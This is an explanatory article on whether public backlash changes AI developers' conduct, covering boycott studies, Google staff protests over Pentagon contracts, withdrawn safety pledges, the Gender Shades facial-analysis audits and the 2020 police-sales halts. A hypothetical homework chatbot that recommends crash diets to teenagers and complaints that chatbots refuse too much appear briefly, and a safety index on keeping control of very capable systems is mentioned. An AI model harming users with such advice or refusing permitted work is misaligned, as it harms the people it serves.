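# Has Public Backlash Changed How AI Developers Behave?

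## What counts as backlash and as changed behavior

Public backlash against AI developers means open, collective disapproval of them by users, staff, the press, researchers or the wider public. Since 2016 people have signed petitions, quit jobs, cancelled subscriptions and published exposés over military contracts, chatbots, image generators and the agreements that some companies made their employees sign. Observers disagree about whether any of this changes what the companies do, and there is evidence for both views in Google's conduct. In 2018, after a staff protest, Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage with AI. In 2026 it signed a broader Pentagon contract despite another staff protest. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, named Google among eight companies in its May 1 agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google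 DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

A fair judgment of whether backlash worked depends on who was pressing the company, what they asked for, and how long anyone kept checking. This case would have counted as a win for the protesters in 2018, but someone who first looked at it in 2026 would probably call protest useless.

### Who can press a developer

Disapproval puts pressure on a company only when its managers expect a loss from it. Reputational pressure is the prospect of losing customers, staff, investors or political goodwill because people think worse of the company. Some critics also have leverage, meaning control over something the company needs, such as labor, revenue, permits or legal permission. The groups that press AI developers differ a good deal in how much leverage they have.

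Users can stop paying for a product or, if it is free, stop using it. One user leaving makes little difference, so users' power depends on many people leaving at about the same time and staying away.

Employees can withhold labor, they know things that outsiders do not, and they can object before a decision is final. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June 2026 over the company's Pentagon contracts and accused management of having lost its moral compass. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is a first-hand account by Alex Turner, a researcher at the company's AI lab, of how he tried to stop the deal from inside and then left. Resigning withdraws a person's labor but also ends their chance to argue from within. Even a completely successful staff protest may change little if a rival takes the contract, an outcome known as substitution.

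Journalists and outside auditors control almost nothing that a developer needs to operate. They can deny a developer a good reputation, but they contribute more by providing information that others act on. *The Intercept* went to court for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on the documents it obtained. Auditors can test a product, publish its faults and test it again later. Researchers who study AI incidents have begun to ask whether such exposure leads developers to fix the faults.

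Regulators and courts can fine a company, order it to stop a practice, or keep a product off the market, whether or not the public is still angry. But public anger often helps prompt them to act, which makes their influence hard to separate from that of the critics who spoke first.

### Five questions to ask of a case

Five questions help to settle what a given episode of backlash achieved.

- What did the critics demand? A demand can be narrow (drop this contract) or sweeping (do no military work), and a company may meet the narrow one while ignoring the sweeping one.
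- What did the company concede? A concession is a step that grants at least part of what the critics demanded.
- Has anyone outside the company verified the change? Until outsiders confirm it by testing, documents or the company's conduct, it remains an announced change.
- Who else was pressing? A developer that yields after a front-page story may have yielded to a regulator's letter, a large customer or an investor.
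- Does the change still stand? A company can withdraw or weaken a concession later, which is a reversal, and it seldom does so with a press release.

A company's own announcement is weak evidence that its behavior has changed. Suppose a firm called Tamarind sells a homework chatbot, and parents discover that it recommends crash diets to teenagers. After a newspaper runs the story, forty thousand parents sign a petition demanding that the chatbot give no diet advice to anyone under 18 and that Tamarind let outside researchers test it. Nine days later, the company announces "stronger protections for teens" on its blog.

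That post describes what Tamarind is offering, which answers the question about the concession. It omits the demand for outside testing, so a reader who missed the petition will assume that the parents got everything they wanted. It also omits the letter that a state attorney general sent the company a week earlier. No outsider has yet tested the filter by opening an account as a fifteen-year-old and asking for a diet. If Tamarind loosens the filter the following spring because teenagers complain that the chatbot refuses too much, the post on its website will still describe the stricter version.

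### What researchers know about boycotts in general

Corporate boycotts have been studied for much longer than AI controversies, and much of that research comes from Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King searched five national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. King found 133 boycotts with 189 targets, since some boycotts named several companies, and analyzed 177 of the targets after excluding those with missing data or other big news on the same days.

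King first asked whether investors cared. For each target the study compares the stock's actual return around the announcement with the return that its past behavior would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

King estimated a and b from the stock's daily movements against the whole market over the 239 days before, then added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. On average, the shares fell 0.46% below expectation. The average effect was small and the results varied widely (the standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points), so many boycotted companies' shares did better than predicted.

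Continued coverage did more damage. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from King's own business school, puts the further loss at 0.7% for each day of national coverage. In the paper, however, each newspaper report that a boycott had already received worsened the share-price reaction to the next day of coverage by about 0.7 percentage points. An early follow-up story might do no harm, and the losses came with repeated coverage. Moving from the average amount of past coverage to the most that any boycott received brought a fall of about 2.8%. Few boycotts received that much. The average target drew less than one further article after the announcement, and none drew more than six.

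The Kellogg School reports that about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, but the share varies by sample. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a summary of King's earlier research in which 53 of 144 companies (37%) gave in. In a later sample of 210 boycotts, which King collected with Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule, about 22% won a concession.

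The earlier research also offers the best clue to which companies yield. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a great deal of media attention, and that this attention mattered more when the company's reputation had recently declined. A previous fall in sales made no significant difference. The 2011 figures point the same way. A drop in share price weakly predicted a concession, but no longer did once King accounted for the number of newspaper reports. However, newspapers do not pick their stories at random, and a grievance strong enough to stay in the news for weeks may be one that managers would find hard to answer even without the coverage.

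Two features of these studies limit how well their findings apply to AI developers. The sample includes only boycotts covered by a national newspaper, and King warns against generalizing beyond them. In later work on a similar sample, McDonnell and King think companies probably did nothing about boycotts that got little or no coverage. If so, the success rate for all boycotts is well below a quarter. The sample also includes only publicly traded companies, and a privately held developer has no daily share price that bad news could lower.

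The other feature is the definition of success. King counted a concession when a company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised, within six months, to meet their demands. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with the company's logo on a gold tooth. Toyota pulled the advertisement, which the public could confirm. As part of the same concession, it announced that it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%, but confirming that would have required seeing its accounts some years later. The quarter is therefore the rate at which companies made promises. None of these studies measured the rate at which companies kept them, which can't be higher.

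### Sales usually recover

Most boycotters try to cut a company's revenue, and most fail. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said this is because shoppers are creatures of habit and because the people who join a boycott are often not customers, as with animal-rights activists who boycott a fried-chicken chain. With so many boycotts competing for attention, King thought companies might do better to wait them out.

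In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin food company, praised President Trump, and many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu tracked the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products. Sales rose 22% for two weeks, but after three weeks the researchers could detect no increase. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023) explains that only about 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and so could buy less, while any Trump supporter could buy its products.

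Bud Light is the well-known exception. After it worked with a transgender influencer in April 2023, its sales fell 28% over three months (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, 2024). One likely reason is that drinkers could easily switch to another light beer. Even in the Goya case, the boycott had the most effect on products with close substitutes, such as beans, and much less on the company's adobo seasoning, Liaukonyte told MPR News (*Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023).

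Larger studies differ on how long customers' reactions last. Danye Wang and two co-authors studied store visits and card payments for more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, and found that foot traffic nearly always returned to normal within six weeks of bad news about a company's social or environmental conduct. Wang also advised companies to wait for the reaction to pass, and University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) adds that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power than shoppers. By contrast, BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026) describes research by Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell on 116 occasions when a company took a controversial social stance. Customers who agreed spent about 19% more, those who objected spent about 12% less, and the effects were still detectable a year later.

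These results conflict less than they seem to. Wang also found that in many markets first-time shoppers made up for the ones who left. Opposite reactions can cancel out in a store's totals, and Conway and Boxell detected them by sorting customers by their views. The net effect on a company depends on who its customers are, so a boycott can be sincere, widespread and lasting and still leave revenue about the same.

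Social media have made boycotts easier to start, but not obviously more costly to the target. *From Consumers to Culture Wars*, by Graphika, which analyzes online networks, covers 30 prominent campaigns against US companies between June 2025 and March 2026. In 83% of them, the effect was mainly on reputation. Only 17% produced any visible financial signal, and Graphika counted even a public response from the company as one. It chose the campaigns for their visibility, so ordinary hashtag boycotts presumably have less effect.

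### Answering a different question

A company that worries about its reputation more than its sales can respond to a boycott by publicizing its good works, which is easier than giving in. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted the press releases in which firms did this, covering charity, disaster relief, environmental programs, and support for schools and the arts. In 221 cases, they paired a boycotted firm with one of similar size, reputation and past habits that was not being boycotted at the time, then compared the six months before each boycott with the six months after.

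The boycotted firms' average number of good-works releases rose from 2.4 to 3.4, while the comparison firms' average fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. Only good-works releases increased at the boycotted firms, not their other press releases. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of good-works releases by 12%. None of the releases that followed a boycott mentioned it. They were also no more likely than earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger.

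McDonnell and King interpret this as dilution. A firm that replies directly to its critics gives their complaint more weight, whereas news about a scholarship fund changes the subject. The finding shows that a company can respond to pressure visibly and at some expense without changing the practice people complained about. It does not show that firms do good works instead of meeting demands, because McDonnell and King did not test whether the same firms also conceded. Anyone judging an AI developer's response has to compare it with the original demand, because a new grant program or child-safety partnership may be real but unrelated to that demand.

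King's later work with McDonnell and Soule still gives some reason to take symbolic steps seriously. They followed 300 large corporations and looked at two common responses to activism, setting up a social responsibility committee and publishing a regular report on the subject. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), both usually become permanent, and they bring in staff who care about the issue, sometimes including former activists. The firms that activists targeted most were the most likely to take these first steps and to go further later. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years. In 1999, after campus protests, it adopted a code of conduct for those factories and began auditing them, and in 2001 it created a responsibility committee and issued its first report. A committee that survives for a decade shows that a concession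 has lasted, but finding out whether factory conditions improved requires inspecting the factories.

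## Four views on whether public pressure works

Boycotts seldom cost a company much money, yet some companies give in to them. People who follow the AI industry disagree about what to expect from developers. Some think developers are unusually easy to pressure because they depend on people who can leave. Others think pressure gets companies to make announcements that they later take back. A third group expects results only when protest reaches someone with the power to compel developers to act, and a fourth thinks public anger is a bad way to decide what a developer should do. Several of the people cited below hold more than one of these views.

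### Developers depend on people who can leave

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI lab DeepMind, said that researchers who disliked a company's aims should "vote with their feet". Researchers were scarce, so each had a lot of power. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, opens with that remark and then explains why AI workers had been winning.

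Belfield looked at campaigns from 2013 to 2019. After about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018, the company gave up its Pentagon drone contract. The same year, fifty researchers refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its partnership with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. A one-day walkout by 20,000 Google employees and contractors over sexual harassment helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration.

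Belfield credits these wins to a shared culture and strong bargaining power. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and had acted together before. Companies and governments needed researchers' expertise to understand a new subject, so researchers could reach decision-makers before they had formed firm opinions.

Bargaining power is the ability to make the other side suffer losses if it refuses to agree, and to avoid or withstand losses from refusal oneself. Belfield took five factors from research on unions and employers and asked whether each favored AI workers.

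| Factor | Did it favor AI workers in 2020? | What Belfield thought might change |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Yes. Online services need constant upkeep, and companies that serve the public worry about its opinion. | Very little |
| The structure of bargaining | No. Few tech workers belong to unions, and many sign agreements that stop them from speaking publicly. | Outside groups might offer legal or financial help |
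| How the work gets done | Yes. Skilled staff are hard to replace, and a skeleton crew can't keep the company going. | Companies might shift from research to work that needs less skill |
| The labor market | Yes. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. | More graduates would arrive, though demand might grow as fast |
| Commitment to acting together | Mostly. In a small UK survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought harmful, against 5% of all tech workers. | A larger workforce might share less of the culture |

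An appendix goes further and treats employees as holding a veto, because the leading companies could take up military AI only if the government, the managers and the staff all agreed. Google's 2026 contract counts against this, since managers signed it over their employees' objections. Belfield had already warned in 2020 that the opportunity for influence might be shrinking, and that the people who favored working with militaries might prove more united. The paper's campaigns are illustrations, and most of them succeeded, so they can suggest why some protests win but not how often they do.

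Pressure may also change companies that nobody is protesting against. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) reports interviews with people who try to make their own employers take responsible AI seriously. Six of them said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing". Boycott studies would miss this effect because they measure concessions only at the targeted company. However, the interviewees described how they persuade managers, and a manager's support doesn't guarantee a safer product.

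### Concessions that companies take back

Laura Nolan, an engineer at Google for nine years, left in 2018 over the drone contract, according to the Internet Health Report (2022). Google also published principles in 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. Laura Nolan told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan why staff now have less influence, in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

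Part of the explanation is economic. Tech companies have laid people off and want to move the money into AI, which they think may replace engineers. Workers in the industry never organized effectively because employers had usually treated them well. Google also learned from the 2018 protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Laura Nolan said organizing inside the company is now harder. Belfield had listed mailing lists and internal chat rooms among the tools that made the activism possible.

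An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that some colleagues hadn't heard of the 2026 protest letter, because the company never clearly announced the contract. The letter had about a thousand signatures, a third as many as in 2018.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. In TechCrunch's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026), he said that four leading developers had all broken their own promises. Google dropped its weapons pledge, OpenAI took the word "safety" out of its mission statement, and Elon Musk's xAI shut down its safety team. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew its promise not to release more powerful systems until it was confident they would do no harm. These were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. Only Google's pledge was clearly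 a response to protest, so the list is better evidence about whether developers keep voluntary commitments in general than about whether they keep concessions to public pressure.

Other critics also track the companies' conduct. The campaign group ControlAI maintains *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of broken promises and shifting statements. Tegmark's institute publishes a regular index in which outside reviewers grade the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the July 2026 edition, for which seven reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

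The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and the companies' own disclosures, and several share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Their sources are good evidence of what the companies had promised but weaker evidence of what went on in their labs. If a developer deletes a pledge it never had occasion to keep, its behavior may not change.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as the reason. According to Futurism, he told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a different problem from the one Laura Nolan described. If staff have lost power, better organizing might win some of it back, but if the reason is competition, organizing at one company will do little because its rivals can still go ahead.

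Companies in other industries have backtracked in the same way. Philip Balsiger's *Explaining Dynamic Strategies for Defending Company Legitimacy* compares campaigns against sweatshop labor in France and Switzerland. In both countries, some firms made early concessions and later withdrew them.

Research by McDonnell, King and Soule on large American corporations is more encouraging. According to Kellogg Insight, the share with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13% in 1993 to 28% in 2009. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, the three argue that companies adopt these measures to defend themselves and become more open to later demands as a result. A committee is harder to remove than a sentence on a website because its members will defend it, but a company can still abolish a team, as xAI did.

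### Reaching someone who can compel

Tegmark thinks the remedy for broken promises is law, and that the developers should have gone to the government together and asked it to make their promises binding on "even our most sloppy competitors". He told TechCrunch that a health inspector who finds rats in a sandwich shop's kitchen can stop it from selling sandwiches, but nobody has that power over a company selling AI girlfriends to children. On this view, a protest against a company does most good when it leads a legislator, regulator or court to act.

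The best support comes from *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016), by Marc Dixon and colleagues, which studied activist organizations' campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with success, whereas most statistical studies estimate how much each factor adds on average. Far-reaching protest helped activists when the target was highly visible, and when the protest came with supportive state action or heavy media scrutiny. More than one combination led to success, and more than one led to an outcome that suited the company.

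The study only partly supports this third view, because heavy press scrutiny seems to have had the same effect in some campaigns as state action had in others, and journalists can't compel anyone. The study fits King's finding about media attention just as well. This kind of pattern also can't show whether officials acted because of the protest or would have acted anyway.

The state may also side with the company. *Can Civil Resistance Work Against Corporations* (2017), a pilot study, found that campaigns won more concessions when they lasted, and when they targeted a large company or one that was changing its leaders. Companies conceded less in industries that the state depends on heavily, and military AI may be becoming one. In early 2026 Anthropic refused an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use an AI model for any purpose the law allows. The Pentagon blacklisted the company,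 and rivals accepted the terms, as Axios' *The death of AI idealism* recounts. The Pentagon used its power against what the protesters wanted.

Some critics object to regulation itself. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. Sacks argued that an AI regulator would hobble American companies and delay new models in long queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The two disagree about how much regulation harms industry, but Sacks's argument assumes that a regulator would change what developers do.

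### Public anger as a poor guide

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued on democratic grounds against yielding to critics. When OpenAI's Pentagon contract caused an outcry in early March 2026, he took questions on X and rejected the idea that "unelected leaders of private companies" should have as much power as an elected government, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. On military operations, he told staff, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*.

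This argument is strong because the people who sign an open letter, unlike a government, don't answer to voters. If a few thousand engineers could overrule defense policy, they would have a power that no voter gave them.

Still, Altman did not follow the principle fully. He also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). Beatrice Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then renegotiating the contract to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance of Americans.

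The principle settles who commands the army, but not whether a company has to sell to it. The law also has gaps. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

Other executives treat criticism as feedback on the product. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Microsoft's Windows division, posted about turning Windows into a system for AI agents, and users were so hostile that he turned off replies. He later told customers that the company had noticed their feedback. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called people who find AI underwhelming "cynics", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO pushes back against critics after recent Windows AI backlash*.

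Amodei was more sympathetic in August 2026, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises, and that actually curing cancer would win back more trust than marketing. That may well be right about people who find AI disappointing, but it does little to address the concerns of people who object to what the product does when it works, such as employees who don't want the military to use it.

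King suggested to Northwestern IPR that companies might wait boycotts out because the public has a short attention span. This reasoning does not depend on who has the right to decide. Waiting works only if the press coverage that makes companies listen dies down. For managers who follow this advice, the merits of a complaint matter less than how long reporters stay interested.

People who fear catastrophic risks from AI have a further reason to doubt that public pressure works. They worry that companies busy with the latest headlines will neglect dangers that never make the news. Outrage usually depends on a victim, a picture or a leaked document, and some of the gravest dangers may produce none of these until it is too late. In the July 2026 index, the industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers whether companies could keep control of a very capable system. *AI Safety Is Not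 A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Alexander was answering people who suspected the opposite, that companies talk about extinction to distract the public from harms such as plagiarism and water use. Alexander replied that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies. Both complaints assume that attention to one harm takes attention away from another. That may be wrong, since a scandal over a small harm could lead a company to hire people who then look for larger ones.

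### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about causation. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies had made some improvements over successive editions of the index, citing Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. But California had recently passed the first US law requiring the most advanced developers to disclose safety information, so the index was not the only pressure toward openness. The most informative cases are those where critics named some companies but not similar ones, because the unnamed companies show what would have happened anyway.

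Observers also disagree about whether concessions last, and the wins Belfield described were only a year or two old. Critics who track pledges by reading companies' websites also can't tell whether a company ever followed its pledges in practice.

The views also differ on how much customers matter. Belfield thought companies serving the public were more exposed to public pressure than those selling to a few large clients. But in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King reports that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no less than people who did not support it. Disliking AI may not stop people from using it either. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* mentions a 20-year-old student who feels she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics. The article says the labs may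 regret ignoring this dislike once they have public shareholders to satisfy.

The views differ on whether companies change when no regulator is involved. The most relevant cases are those in which a regulator acted before the public did, or never acted.

Pressure can push AI developers away from safety, though people who put their hopes in it usually assume the opposite. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic to accept fewer limits, and users can push the same way when they complain that a chatbot refuses too much. Public gloom about AI could have a similar effect. Altman has dismissed Amodei's warnings about job losses as "fear-based marketing", and a developer that wanted to be better liked might warn people less.

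Even outsiders with strong leverage can do little about risks they cannot see, because they don't know what to ask for. They could demand inspections instead of a particular fix, but they would need a reason to ask before anything had visibly gone wrong.

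## Does being named in public make developers fix their products?

The closest thing to a controlled test of public criticism involves software that labels photographed faces as male or female. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published an audit called Gender Shades. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, which sells Face++, and reported that all three companies' products mislabeled darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto, examined whether the companies had done anything about it. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products and also tested two that the first audit had not named, from Amazon and from Kairos, a small private company.

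### How the audit worked

The companies sold their software through an API, which lets one program send a photo to another and get an answer back. The auditors used it as any paying developer would, sending photos for which they already knew the right answers.

Existing sets of test photographs were poorly suited to this. In some widely used ones as few as 5.4% of the people were darker-skinned, or as few as 22.5% were women, so a product could score well while failing both groups. Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from portraits of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% were darker-skinned. With a dermatologist's help they graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin types. They then scored darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men separately:

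error for a group = faces labeled wrongly ÷ faces in the group that the product labeled at all

Faces that a product failed to detect dropped out of the calculation, so a product lost no points for not seeing someone.

The auditors notified the companies by following a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper to all three companies with the company names removed. On February 9, 2018, *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies, and on February 24 Buolamwini presented them at a conference. The auditors designed the audit to name several competitors at once, so that if one company repaired its product, the others would look worse by comparison. Reporters were also more likely to be interested in a ranking than in a single failure.

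Between the two tests the auditors did not give the photographs to anyone, so the companies could not simply train their software on them.

### What the companies fixed

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ all released new versions within seven months of the private notice, taking 66, 189 and 190 days respectively. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM and 30.4 at Face++, with Microsoft in between. The error rate for lighter-skinned men barely changed because it was already close to zero.

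| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.66% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
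| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.60% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

In August 2018, all five products did worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon mislabeled 31.4% of them and Kairos 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

This change has been verified, and IBM's case shows why outside testing was useful. IBM built its own copy of the benchmark and announced an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini had counted every answer. Customers who relied on IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was almost gone, when the product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

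Fixing the errors on darker-skinned women was also in the companies' interest, because it made their products more accurate overall and customers were paying for accuracy. Critics who ask a company to give up revenue will probably have a harder time.

### Would they have improved anyway?

Measuring the effect of being named requires comparing the improvement at the named companies with the improvement at the unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. Nobody tested those two in 2017, so their improvement is unknown. Facial analysis was improving across the industry, and Amazon and Kairos may have improved just as much as the named companies from a worse start.

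General progress probably explains some of the improvement but not all of it. For Amazon to have improved by as many percentage points as the named companies, it would have had to mislabel between 49% and 62% of darker-skinned women in 2017. Random guessing would mislabel about 50%. Kairos would have had to mislabel between 40% and 53%, while IBM, the worst of the three named companies, started at about 35%.

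The choice of companies is a more serious problem. Buolamwini and Gebru picked the original three partly for their market share and influence, and such companies may be quicker to fix any published fault. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its technology to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the audit and had a reason to improve, so using it as a comparison would make naming look less effective than it was. Amazon is a better comparison for IBM and Microsoft because it is of similar size. But that leaves only one company that Gender Shades did not name, and its managers may simply have cared less.

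It is also hard to separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of information. The named companies received a precise report of the defect two months before the public did, and IBM had a new version ready by the conference, where Buolamwini showed its updated results. A diligent engineering team might have fixed the fault without any publicity. But Amazon, which was not named, could also read the published paper, and six months later its product had the widest gap of the five.

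### Repairs where the auditors looked

Raji and Buolamwini published Amazon's score in January 2019. Nine months later, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon again, along with Microsoft and Clarifai, a company that no public audit had covered. It used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and tried five tasks. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

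| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age (within 8 years) | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On gender, Amazon's gap had fallen from 31 points to half a point, while the company that nobody had audited had results similar to Microsoft's in 2017. The two Amazon figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different photographs, but this is a second round in which the named companies did well and the unnamed one did not. That makes the case for naming much stronger than the 2018 results alone did.

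Microsoft and Amazon were both about 29 points less accurate at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for their best group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks on which the public has tested them. That reading is reasonable, but nobody had measured the age gap earlier, so it may have been shrinking too. Each group also had 20 celebrities, so a single person whose age the software always got wrong would move that group's score by five points. Clarifai's smaller gap doesn't reflect well on it either, since it estimated age correctly only 55% of the time overall, against Microsoft's 74%.

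Police use face matching, which compares a photograph with others to identify someone, and do not need software that guesses gender. When NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms in 2019, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The rates were generally highest for African American women. A company could honestly say it had fixed its gender labels and still sell face matching software that is less accurate for these women.

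Fixing a product can also cause harm. IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces to make its software less biased, but it took them from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people in them. Raji and colleagues also object to gender labeling itself, because it excludes transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

Two of the three companies in the original audit have since stopped selling the feature. IBM shut down its service in 2020. Microsoft removed its classifiers for gender, age and emotion from general use in 2022, as described in its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, and kept them only for a few accessibility tools, such as an app for blind people. By then the gap that auditors had found in Microsoft's gender labels was almost gone, so removing the classifiers went well beyond fixing that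 gap.

### The 2020 halts on sales to police

Some critics wanted companies to stop selling facial recognition to police altogether, but for about two years the large companies did not agree to do so. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service, which matched 28 of them to criminal mugshots. Amazon disputed the test. Civil rights groups and some Amazon investors kept asking the company to stop selling to police, according to Fortune (2020), and a shareholders' letter cited Gender Shades.

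Then IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced halts within four days in the second week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Congress was considering police reform at the time. The audits gave the companies a respectable reason to stop, but the evidence of bias was already two years old, and the timing suggests that the protests and the prospect of legislation prompted the halts. The companies made quite different promises, which have had different outcomes.

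IBM made the broadest commitment of any company and has since backtracked the most. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. About two months later, IBM took a £7 million contract from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for a system that would let police search a national database for matches, as reported in Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. In September 2020, IBM singled out one-to-many matching, which checks one face against a whole database, as the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

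Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* revealed that IBM signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a one-to-many system for the Home Office. The contract runs until June 27, 2028, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists facial matching for law enforcement as the project's last stage. IBM replied that the platform is not general purpose and cannot pick faces out of a crowd because it does not take in video. That is a fair answer to the charge of mass surveillance, but a weaker one to IBM's own 2020 warning, which was about searching databases and did not depend on video. Krishna's letter disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, judging by the archived copies that TechSpot checked. In practice IBM has reversed its position, though it can deny this by saying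 the platform is not "general purpose".

Amazon at first promised only a one-year halt, saying it hoped this "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. The halt covers only police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and organizations looking for trafficking victims kept their access, as The Express Tribune reported. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure did not indicate a breach of the halt, because the service does many things besides comparing faces.

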